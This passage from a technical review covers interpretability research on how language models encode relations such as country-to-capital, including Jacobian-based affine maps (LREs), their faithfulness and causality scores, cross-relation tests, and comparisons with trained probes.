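- For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens beats a matrix made from all the model's attention heads.
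- Feucht and colleagues did not expect opposites to work, for the same reason that rules out an offset for antonyms.

They also tested relations from Todd and colleagues' collection, many of which failed. Some map many subjects to one object, such as words to their first letters. Others, such as states to their national parks, may be too complex for the model to represent directly this way.

The lenses have full measured rank, so strictly speaking they do not project hidden states into a smaller subspace. One head's matrix has a rank of at most 128, but 80 heads together can cover all 4,096 dimensions. Accuracy stayed about the same when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest directions, so a few hundred dimensions are enough for the arithmetic. In a later talk, *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, Feucht (2026) notes that removing the weaker directions doesn't improve accuracy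 either.

This is evidence of regular geometry, but not evidence that the model subtracts *Greece* from *Athens* when it recalls a capital. Feucht and colleagues speculate that the offset they calculate may be the same vector that Merullo and colleagues found in feed-forward networks. Those networks come after the concept heads and could have learned to use their output. One could test this by inserting the calculated offset into the model. One could also compare the two vectors in a single model, since the existing results come from two different ones, Llama-2-7b and GPT-2 Medium.

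### Tests on models from 2025

In newer models, replacing one word in a sentence produces very regular offsets. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, examined Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". They took the hidden state at the full stop and tested whether replacing the subject or object changed it by the same vector in different sentences. They kept the input sentences among the candidate answers.

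Their explanation is that a sentence's vector is approximately a sum with one part for each word in its grammatical role. Write $f_i$ for the vector of a word and $r_i$ for that of its role. The hidden state is then

$$h\approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^{\top}\Big)+b,$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ turns the table of products into one long vector. If only the subject changes, the other parts and $b$ cancel when we subtract one sentence from the other, so the offset is the same whatever the verb and object are. The formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the three language models' hidden states and more than 90% in three models designed to produce sentence embeddings. Analogies calculated from the formula were at least as accurate as those calculated from the actual vectors.

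In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, offsets for the same change of subject, such as replacing *actor* with *linguist*, had an average cosine of 0.89, compared with 0.295 for inflectional relations in word2vec. But this is an easier case than going from a country to its capital, because the same two words are swapped every time, while "capital of" involves a different pair for each country.

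The evidence from newer models is less favourable for relations between words. Liu and colleagues found little evidence of parallelograms in the models they tested, but they compared raw hidden states, the same method that gave Feucht and colleagues their weaker results on Llama-2-7b. Applying a concept lens to the newer models would show whether spelling and other irrelevant information also hides parallelograms there.

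## Affine maps from subject to object in GPT-J

An affine map may capture a relation even when a vector offset does not. Hernandez and colleagues looked for such maps mainly in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

In "Miles Davis plays the", $s$ is again the hidden state at the end of the name after an earlier layer, and $o$ is the final hidden state that decodes as "trumpet". If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, the remaining layers define a function $o=F(s)$. This function is nonlinear, but Hernandez and colleagues tested whether $Ws+b$ approximates it for subjects of the same relation.

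### Estimating the map from the model's own slopes

Hernandez and colleagues calculated $W$ and $b$ from derivatives of the model. Determining them by regression would take more than 4,000 pairs, and several of the relations have only about 20.

The Jacobian $J$ of $F$ is a table of slopes. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ says how fast the $i$-th number in $o$ changes when the $j$-th number in $s$ changes slightly. For GPT-J, the table has almost 17 million entries, all from a single prompt. Together with the value of $F$ at one subject $s_0$, the slopes give a first-order Taylor approximation:

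$$F(s)\approx F(s_0)+J(s-s_0)=Js+\big[F(s_0)-Js_0\big].$$

The right-hand side is an affine map, with the Jacobian as its matrix and the expression in square brackets as its fixed vector. Such a map approximates any smooth function well close to $s_0$, so the test is whether a map calculated from a few musicians gives the right instrument for others, whose hidden states may be far away.

To make the map less dependent on one subject, Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight:

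$$W=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}J_i,\qquad b=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big[F(s_i)-J_is_i\big].$$

When they calculated $J_i$ for one subject, they put the other seven facts before it in the prompt to make the model more likely to answer with an instrument. The averages are correct if $F$ is an affine function plus an error whose values and slopes both average to zero over the subjects. Results levelled off after about five examples for most relations, and eight was the most that fitted in one GPU's memory.

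The model does not have to get the eight facts right. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that examples the model answered wrongly worked as well. This makes sense because the Jacobian records how the model's output changes with the subject's vector, whatever the true answer is.

### Why the matrix needs a scaling factor

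The change produced by the averaged matrix is usually in about the right direction but too small. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation, which rescales a hidden state to a standard size before a layer uses it. Doubling the length of $s$ therefore doesn't change what the next layer receives.

A two-dimensional example shows how this flattens the slopes. Suppose $F$ only rescales its input to length 1, and take two subjects, (10,0) and (0,10), which $F$ sends to (1,0) and (0,1). At (10,0), a small change in the second coordinate changes the output by a tenth of that amount, and a small change in the first has no effect. At (0,10), the coordinates swap roles. The average Jacobian therefore multiplies both coordinates by 0.05. For the step from the first subject to the second, (−10,10), it predicts a change of (−0.5,0.5). The real change is (−1,1), which is in the same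 direction but twice as long.

In GPT-J, the shortfall is larger. The real change between two subjects was on average 2.5 times the predicted one for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times for countries and their capitals. Hernandez and colleagues corrected for this with a factor $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s)=\beta Ws+b.$$

The model also normalises $o$ before decoding it, so multiplying both terms by the same number would not change the answer. What $\beta$ changes is the balance between them. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, show why this balance matters by rewriting the unscaled map as

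$$Ws+b=\frac18\sum_i F(s_i)+\frac18\sum_i J_i(s-s_i).$$

The first sum is the same for every subject, so if the second sum is too small, the first dominates and the map gives much the same object for every subject.

Hernandez and colleagues used $\beta=2.25$ for every relation in GPT-J, which raised average faithfulness to 0.59, from 0.43 at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0$ the map is $b$ and doesn't depend on the subject, yet it matched the model 17% of the time.

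### Faithfulness on 47 relations

If $D(\cdot)_t$ is the score that the output layer gives to token $t$, the map is faithful for a subject when

$$\arg\max_t D(\mathrm{LRE}(s))_t=\arg\max_t D(F(s))_t.$$

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects that meet this condition. Only the object's first token counts, which inflates the score for objects whose names begin the same way, such as universities.

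The data set has 47 relations in four categories. Hernandez and colleagues kept only the facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so an affine map that predicts the same token as the model also gives the right answer.

| Category | Example | Relations | Facts | Correct in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | The Space Needle : Seattle | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 |
| Commonsense | banana : yellow | 8 | 374 | 219 |
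| Linguistic | close : closed | 6 | 806 | 507 |
| Bias | doctor : man | 7 | 213 | 96 |

They repeated every test with 24 random sets of eight examples, and the next table shows the average results for some of the relations. The "Answers" column lists the number of different objects in the data, and the causality scores come from the editing test described below.

| Relation | Answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
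|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Musician to instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Country to currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
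| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Faithfulness was above 0.60 for 48% of the relations. The relation in the Miles Davis example falls just below this threshold. The threshold is easier to reach when a relation has few possible answers, and nine of the relations above it have at most six. For example, the map for whether an occupation suggests an old or a young person scores 0.68, not far above the 0.50 expected from a coin toss. But comparatives and past tenses have dozens of possible answers, and for each relation one matrix and one vector reproduce nearly all of them.

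No method that Hernandez and colleagues tried got above 6% for company CEOs, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. Changing the layer or the eight examples did not help, so the model must get from company to CEO in some way that a single affine map of this kind does not capture. Most of the worst relations have names of people or companies as answers, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many such names for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

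### Comparison with an offset and other simple maps

Hernandez and colleagues also tried four simpler methods, and the LRE was more faithful than all of them in every category:

- The identity applies the output layer directly to $s$, which is the logit lens.
- The offset adds the average of $o-s$ over eight examples.
- Linear regression fits a map to the same number of examples.
- The embedding version calculates an LRE from the subject's starting embedding instead of its hidden state at a later layer.

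The regression result is weak evidence about whether the relations are linear, because eight pairs leave almost all of a matrix with 17 million entries undetermined. The failure of the embedding version is more informative, because it shows that an LRE describes how the model reads out a fact after the early layers have added it to the subject's hidden state. The maps also worked about as well on hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject's name, which is consistent with this explanation.

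The offset's poor performance matters because the matrix would be unnecessary if adding a fixed vector were enough to get from a musician to an instrument. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tested $W$ and $b$ separately on relations adapted from BATS. In GPT-J, the matrix alone reached 90% faithfulness on 14 relations between word forms, compared with 95% for the whole affine map. Adding a fixed vector alone could not reproduce these relations. Inflections had the most regular offsets of any relation type in word2vec, so a regular offset between word embeddings does not mean that an offset can replace a transformer's layers.

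On the other relations, the matrix alone reached 40% and the affine map 61%, so $b$ contributes much more there. When Xia and Kalita asked Llama-7b for the colours of things in several languages, the matrix alone scored 19%, the fixed vector alone 45% and the two together 70%. Because there are so few colours to choose from, a vector that promotes colour words may account for much of the accuracy.

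These tests do not contradict the offset that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found for capitals in GPT-2 Medium, because one step of a computation can be an offset even if the whole computation is not. They inserted their vector at the final position of the prompt, late in the model, where the hidden state already decodes as the country. The offset in Hernandez and colleagues' comparison has to replace all the computation from the subject's position in an early or middle layer to the last layer at the end of the prompt.

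### Changing the trumpet to a guitar

To test whether the model uses the directions in $W$, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. The singer Cat Stevens plays the guitar, so let $s'$ and $o'$ be the vectors for him and his instrument. If the LRE were exact for both musicians, then

$$o=\beta Ws+b,\qquad o'=\beta Ws'+b,$$

and subtracting gives

$$s'-s=\frac1\beta W^{-1}(o'-o).$$

The vector $b$ cancels, so the test involves only the matrix. Edits of this size were too weak in practice, so Hernandez and colleagues left out the factor $1/\beta$, which makes the edits 2.25 times as large in GPT-J.

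Inverting $W$ directly also fails, because the inverse amplifies errors in the directions that $W$ shrinks. If $W$ multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 0.01, its inverse turns an error of 0.1 in the second direction into 10, which swamps the useful signal in the first. Hernandez and colleagues therefore used a low-rank inverse $W^\dagger$, which keeps only the directions that $W$ stretches most and sets the rest to zero. They kept between 17 and 243 of the 4,096 directions, depending on the relation. Keeping fewer removes directions that the edit needs, while keeping more lets noise dominate the result.

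The complete test for Miles Davis has four steps.

1. Run the model on both musicians and record $s$, $o$ and $o'$.
2. Calculate the edit $\Delta s=W^\dagger(o'-o)$.
3. Run "Miles Davis plays the" again, and replace $s$ with $s+\Delta s$ at the chosen layer.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and count a success if the top token is "guitar".

In symbols, an edit succeeds if

$$\arg\max_t D(F(s+\Delta s))_t=\text{the first token of the new object},$$

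and the causality score is the share of edits that succeed. After this edit, GPT-J continued the sentence with Davis playing guitar live with his band. An edit to *close* made it give *walked* as the past tense.

The average causality score was 0.81. An edit could succeed by just writing "guitar" into the hidden state, so Hernandez and colleagues also tried replacing $s$ with $o'$ or with the output layer's vector for the new object. These replacements behaved differently from the LRE edit across layers. For the plotted relations, the LRE edit's results closely matched those from replacing $s$ with Cat Stevens's hidden state, which were the best results the researchers could expect.

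For almost all relations, the causality score is higher than the faithfulness score. Edits to a country's currency succeeded 98% of the time, although the map gave the right currency only 58% of the time. The map has to produce the answer without the model's own layers, while an edit only has to push the hidden state far enough in a suitable direction for those layers to produce it.

Across relations, faithfulness and causality had a correlation of 0.84. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and rank for each relation to maximise causality, and chose $\beta=2.25$ to make the two scores agree as closely as possible. The correlation was 0.58 with $\beta=1$, and 0.74 when they kept $\beta=2.25$ but chose the other settings to maximise faithfulness. The scores are clearly correlated, but 0.84 is close to the best case.

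Part of the disagreement comes from the edit, which changes one position after one layer. Earlier layers have already processed the original subject, Miles Davis, and attention heads may have copied information about him to later positions. The later the edit, the more information has been copied, so the causality score falls at an earlier layer than faithfulness does.

### The fall in late layers

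Faithfulness also falls in later layers. For athletes and their sports, the map worked on hidden states from about layer 7 to layer 17, then faithfulness dropped steeply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest this happens because a hidden state both represents the current word and helps predict the next one. In "LeBron James plays the sport of", the word after "James" is "plays", so in late layers the state at "James" may lose information about basketball as it encodes that prediction.

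They checked this using prompts without the connecting words, such as "LeBron James basketball", where the sport comes right after the name. With these prompts, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers. This fits their explanation, but some improvement was inevitable because the subject's last token is also the final position. By the last layer, $s$ and $o$ are therefore the same vector, which makes the approximation trivial.

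### The attribute lens

An LRE can also be used to inspect hidden states. Hernandez and colleagues' attribute lens applies an LRE to a hidden state $h$ before the output layer. Decoding the result, $D(\mathrm{LRE}(h))$, shows the likely object of a chosen relation, whereas the logit lens shows the likely next token. When applied to the text "Bill Bradley was a", lenses for sports and universities both gave high scores to facts about Bradley that the text doesn't mention. Bradley was a senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton.

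They used the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J give a false answer. One kind stated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", twice and left a third copy for the model to complete. The other stated it once and added an instruction to repeat it exactly. Each kind had 11,891 prompts, all for facts that the model got right without the distraction. The lens read the hidden state at the last mention of the subject. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the true object was among the top one, two or three tokens.

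| | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood, model's output | 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Repeated falsehood, attribute lens | 54 | 65 | 71 |
| Instruction to repeat, model's output | 3 | 17 | 25 |
| Instruction to repeat, attribute lens | 63 | 73 | 78 |

The hidden state at "England" still contains enough to recover *London* when the model is about to output *Oslo*. This is perhaps not very surprising, because the lens never uses the final position, where the model prepares to output *Oslo*, and the maps give similar results for a subject with no context. The results show that the false statements usually leave the subject's own hidden state intact, but not that the model compares *London* with *Oslo* and rejects *London*.

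### From a good approximation to a mechanism

Hernandez and colleagues note that their 47 relations include no numerical or physical relations, logical inferences or facts that need several steps. They also note that they score only the first token and that the data has one object per subject, even for fruits that come in several colours. This last limit matters little for faithfulness, which compares the map's output with whatever single answer the model gives.

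They also write that language models "implicitly implement" affine maps for some relations, which is a stronger claim than their scores support. If $F$ were affine, its slopes would be the same everywhere, and the real change between two subjects would equal the predicted one. The measured ratios between the two changes are 2.5 to 4.3, so $F$ isn't affine, even for sports and capitals, where the LRE works well. The high scores show only that, over the subjects of these relations, the map's output points closely enough in the right direction for the right token to come first.

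A Jacobian adds up the effects of every route from $s$ to $o$, through all the attention heads and feed-forward networks on the way, so $W$ doesn't correspond to any one part of the network. The same matrix could result from one head that copies the instrument to the end of the prompt or from small contributions in many layers. Finding out which parts respond to the edits would require intervening on the parts themselves.

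Low scores are also ambiguous, because the relation may be nonlinear or slopes at eight subjects may be a poor way to find the map. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) used middle layers of Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 to compare LREs with a probe trained to reproduce the model's predictions. The LREs missed some linear relations that the probe detected. However, a trained probe can find information that the model never uses.

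### Other models

Hernandez and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. The relations that worked well in GPT-J mostly worked well in these models too, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.71. The correlations between faithfulness and causality were similar to GPT-J's, at 0.85 and 0.83.

The average depends on how researchers score the maps. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues repeated the eight-example method on the 47 relations and got a mean of 0.41. They scored each map's output against the true object instead of the model's own answer, which may explain part of the difference from 0.59. They also found that one relation's map often works for related ones.

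On OLMo-3-7B, a model from 2025, Rohweder and colleagues found the same wide spread in faithfulness over 28 relations. As in GPT-J, faithfulness was 0.88 for capitals and very low for fathers (0.07) and CEOs (0.05). But it was much higher than in GPT-J for instruments (0.89 compared with 0.59) and for the countries of landmarks (0.80 compared with 0.36). Some of this increase may come from the method rather than the newer model, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ separately for each relation, using the same subjects that they scored. This favours high scores, yet faithfulness for fathers and CEOs was still near zero.

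Other work on newer models fits affine maps by regression and tests them on subjects left out of the fitting. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used larger sets of facts and predicted the output layer's vector for the answer from the subject's hidden state. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank (1 would be perfect) ranged from 0.44 for facts about films to 0.69 for facts about people. The maps did clearly better than a baseline that always guesses the most common answer.

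Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, fitted maps for 28 relations in versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with seven or eight billion parameters. They measured how much closer in direction each map brought the subject's vector to the object's. Across relations, this improvement correlated at 0.86 to 0.90 with how often the mapped vector decoded to the model's own top token. The two measures largely agree on which relations are close to affine, but Lu and colleagues caution that neither identifies the mechanism that produces the answer.

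## What the fitted relation maps encode

A map fitted to countries and their capitals may encode a broader relation than "capital of", such as one between a country and any well-known city in it. High faithfulness on new countries does not rule this out. A better test is whether the map also works for other relations.

### Applying each map to every other relation

Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation, a test they call cross-evaluation. In the resulting square table, the entry in row $j$ and column $l$ is the share of relation $l$'s subjects for which the map fitted to relation $j$ gives relation $l$'s object. If every map represented only its own relation, only the diagonal would have high scores.

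They kept the language model fixed and trained each map by gradient descent to make the output layer give the first token of the true object. They also used that token for scoring. Their maps therefore differ from the LREs of Hernandez and colleagues, which are based on Jacobians.

On the 47 original relations, most maps worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on another one. Christ and colleagues then built a set of 79 relations, many of which share a kind of answer. In GPT-J, the high scores formed blocks:

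- Gender: the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a character trait each scored around 0.65 on all three relations. The occupation map did better on traits than the trait map itself.
- Country: the maps for the country of a landmark and the country where a language is spoken worked for each other's subjects.
- Antonyms: maps for the opposites of adjectives and nouns were also interchangeable.
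- Identity: the map from computer chips to their manufacturers worked for theorems and the mathematicians they are named after. In both relations, the subject's name tends to contain the answer, so the map only has to copy it.

The gender scores are the weakest evidence, because there are only two possible answers and always giving the more common one scores at least 0.5. The country and antonym relations have many more possible answers.

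Some expected blocks did not appear. The gender of named people, such as actors and athletes, formed a separate block from the gender of roles. Relations about age, such as *sheep* : *lamb* and *intern* : *young*, had nothing in common. So the kind of subject matters as well as the kind of answer. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B showed a similar block structure.

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps are "property extractors" that pick out a property such as gender or country from the subject's vector and represent little about the particular relation.

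### One small network for 47 relations

If many maps overlap, storing them separately is wasteful. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers each, so 47 matrices contain about 788 million numbers in total. Christ and colleagues replaced all 47 matrices with one shared network of under one million numbers. It was more accurate than both the Jacobian-based maps and small matrices trained separately for each relation.

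Stacking the 47 matrices gives a three-way table, or tensor, with one axis for the subject's coordinates, one for the object's and one for the relation. The network compresses all three axes. In one of the sizes they tried, it reduces the subject's vector to 100 numbers, multiplies these by a 100 × 100 matrix, and expands the result back to 4,096 numbers. The small matrix is a weighted sum of four templates $T_k$ that all relations share:

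$$W_r=B\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4}c_k(r)\,T_k\Big)A.$$

$A$ and $B$ do the reducing and expanding. The network calculates the four weights $c_k(r)$ from an embedding of the relation, using one more shared matrix, so the maps for two relations can differ only in these four numbers. The network has 4,096 × (100 + 4 + 100) parameters in the outer matrices and 4 × 100 × 100 in the templates, or about 876,000 in total. Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 lets it represent the fixed vector $b$ too.

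The comparison favours the network, because Christ and colleagues measured its accuracy on the facts they had trained it on, whereas a Jacobian estimated from eight examples cannot memorise the rest. The shared network generalises to new subjects, but much less well than the compression result suggests. When they held out a quarter of the subjects, it matched or beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer on 34 of the 47 relations. On the larger set, its average accuracy for held-out subjects was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the baseline.

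The network can also produce a matrix for a relation absent from training, because it needs only the relation's embedding. With the 79 language relations, this worked only when a training relation was so similar that its map would have worked equally well. With arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", average accuracy on held-out relations was 0.96. The 50 arithmetic relations form a dense, regular series, so a network that has learned "plus 11" and "plus 13" has a good basis for "plus 12", whereas language relations such as "company to CEO" and "fruit to colour" don't form such a series.

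Arithmetic is also a counterexample to the idea that maps only extract properties. The number 13 must map to 19 under "plus 6" and to 10 under "minus 3", and no single property of 13 gives both answers. When Christ and colleagues replaced the relations' embeddings with random vectors, the network still memorised its training facts but did far worse on held-out ones, so it had been using the embeddings' information about each operation.

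### Capitals and largest cities

In arithmetic, we can compare relations that have the same subjects but different objects. Rohweder and colleagues ran a similar test on OLMo-3-7B for facts about the world, combining the fixed vector from one relation's LRE with the matrix $W$ from the LRE of another relation that has the same subjects.

Capitals and largest cities are a suitable pair of relations only if the two cities differ. In Hernandez and colleagues' data, the capital is also the largest city for half of the 18 countries shared by both relations, so cross-evaluation there can hardly distinguish the relations. Rohweder and colleagues used 22 countries where the cities differ and the model names both correctly. They also used 24 athletes, with their sports and playing positions. The table gives the number of correct answers.

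| Relation | Subjects | Own matrix | Other relation's matrix | Fixed vector alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Country to largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete to position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete to sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

Combining the matrix for largest cities with the fixed vector for capitals still gave 12 capitals. The matrix seems to pick out cities associated with the country, while the fixed vector selects the kind of city, much as an offset does in TransE's ranking. The property-extractor account therefore fits the matrix better than it fits the whole affine map, which can distinguish a capital from a largest city.

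Some of the LRE's errors also suggest that the matrix responds to strong associations. It gave Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and Geneva for Switzerland. But matrices are not freely interchangeable, since one estimated from a prompt about currencies gave only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities.

The test is small, and Rohweder and colleagues chose $\beta=3$ after looking at results on some of the same subjects. The father and mother relations would be a harder test, because both answers are people's names and the fixed vector could not separate them by type, but the LREs for both relations almost never give the right name.

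### The matrix in word forms

The fixed vector matters less for relations between word forms, where Xia and Kalita found the matrix alone nearly as faithful as the whole map. A fixed vector can promote a small group of answers, but the plural nouns in their data begin with 47 different tokens, so the answer has to depend on the subject. Prefixes were an exception, and adjectives with the prefix *over-* begin with only four different tokens.

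The result is weaker outside English. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone was 56% faithful in Llama-7b, and the affine map was 68% faithful.

High faithfulness on word forms does not always mean that the matrix represents the change of form. Faithfulness is judged only on the first token, so a map may be counted as correct when it returns the stem. Xia and Kalita checked this by sorting the matrix's top predictions in GPT-J.

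| Relation | Correct form | Stem | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular to plural noun | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb to noun in *-tion* | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| Adjective to noun in *-ness* | 7 | 35 | 6 |

The plural matrix produces plurals, including irregular ones such as *children* and *women*. The matrix for *-ness* mostly repeats the adjective, much like the maps in Christ and colleagues' identity block. They found a similar effect when the map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

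### Directions for single answers

A relation's map can also help to find the direction that represents one answer, such as being located in France. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, did this by running an LRE backwards from the object's vector $o$:

$$v_o=\text{average of }W^\dagger(o-b),\quad\text{scaled to length 1.}$$

$W^\dagger$ is again a low-rank inverse, here of rank 192. To classify a city, they took the dot product of its hidden state with the direction for each country and chose the country with the highest value. Since they no longer needed the LRE to predict a token, they could take $o$ from an earlier layer and average it over all the object's tokens.

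They compared these directions with a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) and with the average hidden state of the subjects that share each answer. To measure causality, they subtracted the old answer's direction from the subject's hidden state at every layer and added the new one's. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, which is easier than making it the top token.

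| Method | Llama-2-7b, accuracy | Llama-2-7b, causality | GPT-J, accuracy | GPT-J, causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted LRE, earlier object layer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Inverted LRE, last layer and first token | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Linear classifier | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average hidden state | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The inverted LRE beat the classifier on both measures, though the gain in accuracy for GPT-J was not statistically significant. The advantage in causality is more relevant here, because a classifier can use any feature that happens to distinguish French cities from others, while the LRE's matrix comes from how the model's output responds to the hidden state.

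The map also seems to contain something that the answers of a relation share. When Chanin and colleagues estimated the LRE from a single example with a different answer, such as a Chinese city for the direction "in France", accuracy was 0.69. With an example that had the same answer, it was only 0.31. They say they do not yet understand why, but the formula suggests a reason. For one city $s_0$, the fixed vector is $b=F(s_0)-Ws_0$. If $s_0$ is in France, $o$ is close to $F(s_0)$, so

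$$W^\dagger(o-b)\approx W^\dagger Ws_0.$$

This is the city's own vector with most directions removed. If $s_0$ is in China, $o-b$ also includes the difference between the vectors for France and China, which a classifier needs.

Even a good direction may not represent the fact it appears to represent. Chanin and colleagues point out that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person with the surname Eastwood. For such names, a map from people to their fathers could match the model's answers by representing a guess based on the surname.

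### A probe trained on the model's answers

The methods so far either calculate slopes or train on true answers. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer and colleagues instead trained a linear probe to reproduce the probabilities that the model gives to a short list of answers. For a hidden state $s$ and an answer $y$, the probe's probability is

$$q(y\mid s)=\frac{e^{w_y\cdot s+b_y}}{\sum_{y'}e^{w_{y'}\cdot s+b_{y'}}}.$$

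It has one vector $w_y$ and one number $b_y$ for each answer. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's probabilities $p$,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_y p(y\mid s_i)\log\frac{p(y\mid s_i)}{q(y\mid s_i)},$$

which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. This is a stricter target than matching the top token, and it needs no true answers.

The subjects were whole sentences, and the relations were their language, tense, truth and subjectivity (whether they state a fact or an opinion). The table shows how well each method predicted the answers of Gemma-2-2B from a middle layer. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly given answers. As a control, Valer and colleagues trained the probe on hidden states shuffled between sentences.

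| Relation | Possible answers | Shuffled control | LRE | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Tense | 3 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Truth | 2 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Subjectivity | 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.98 on language, 0.95 on tense, 0.94 on truth and 0.88 on subjectivity. The LRE came close to the probe only on truth, as in Gemma. The LRE also predicted Llama's answers on subjectivity well, but its prompt made Llama strongly favour one answer.

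Gemma's answers on subjectivity were also nearly constant. A probe can fit constant answers by setting every $w_y$ to zero, so Valer and colleagues calculate a collapse score that approaches 1 in such cases. The score for subjectivity was 0.91, which makes this relation useless as a test of linearity.

Rewording the query had mixed effects. When Valer and colleagues wrote the query about a sentence's language in English, Chinese, Spanish or Italian, the probe's scores for Llama ranged from 0.98 in English to 0.90 in Italian. For Gemma, they were 0.62 in English, 0.65 in Chinese and 0.51 in both Spanish and Italian. Asking whether a sentence was true with the options "True/False", "Valid/Invalid" or "Yes/No" changed the scores by at most 0.02 in the middle layers, though Gemma's earlier layers were more sensitive. Each wording had its own newly trained probe, so the stable scores show that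 each version of the answer is linearly readable, but not that one map works for all wordings.

### Why two estimators can disagree

A Jacobian measures slopes at a few subjects, while a probe fits differences between many subjects. The two slopes can be very different even for a simple function. Suppose $F(s)=\tanh(s)$, which rises steeply near zero and is almost flat elsewhere, with true sentences at $s=3$ and false ones at $s=-3$. The outputs are 0.995 and −0.995, and a line with a slope of about one third fits both, but the slope of $F$ at either point is only about 0.01.

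Although the relation is perfectly linear for these sentences, an LRE estimated from three true sentences and two false ones classifies every sentence as true. Its fixed term is 0.19, while the term that depends on the sentence is only ±0.03. Multiplying the slope by $\beta$ corrects this only if $\beta$ is above 6.5.

Something similar may have happened in Valer and colleagues' comparison. They estimated each LRE from five examples, while the probe had thousands of training sentences. They tried values of $\beta$ up to 5, which was the best value in four of the eight cases, so a larger one might have done better. Xia and Kalita used $\beta=7$. The LREs and the probe also used different prompts, so they were not predicting the same answers. More data and a different target may also explain why *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* found that hidden states linearly predict the output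 layer's vectors for answers, whereas Hernandez and colleagues reported that they do not.

When an LRE succeeds, a probe of Valer and colleagues' form that gives the same top answers always exists. If $u_y$ is the output layer's vector for answer $y$, the LRE's score for $y$ is

$$u_y\cdot(\beta Ws+b)=(\beta W^\top u_y)\cdot s+u_y\cdot b,$$

which has the form $w_y\cdot s+b_y$. (The model's final rescaling does not change which of these scores is highest, provided that $u_y$ includes the output layer's fixed weights.) The reverse does not hold for an LRE estimated from slopes, as the example with $\tanh$ shows. A trained probe that works on new subjects therefore establishes that the answer is linearly readable there, even if the Jacobian method fails. If a well-trained probe fails, that is also better evidence against linearity than a failed Jacobian.

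But the probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe extracts. Valer and colleagues took the hidden state from a run on the sentence alone, but took the answer from a separate run that included the question, so that hidden state was not part of the computation that produced the answer. A Jacobian does describe how the model computes its output from the hidden state, at least near the chosen subjects. It shows which small changes to the hidden state would alter the output, and it needs only a handful of examples.

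## Why affine maps fit some relations and not others

In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues' affine maps reproduced the model's answer for 88% of countries and their capitals, but only 6% of companies and their CEOs. One explanation is that the model saw the capitals more often in training. Another is that a country's vector already points towards its capital before anyone asks about it, while a company's vector doesn't point towards its CEO. Both may be true, since a subject is likely to become known for a fact that appears in thousands of texts.

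### How often the facts occur in training

In 2025, Merullo and colleagues counted how often the subjects and objects of about two dozen factual relations occur together in training data. They used OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two open models whose training text can be reconstructed in training order. This let them count co-occurrences up to any point in training and fit an LRE to the model at that point. For GPT-J, they had counts only for the whole corpus.

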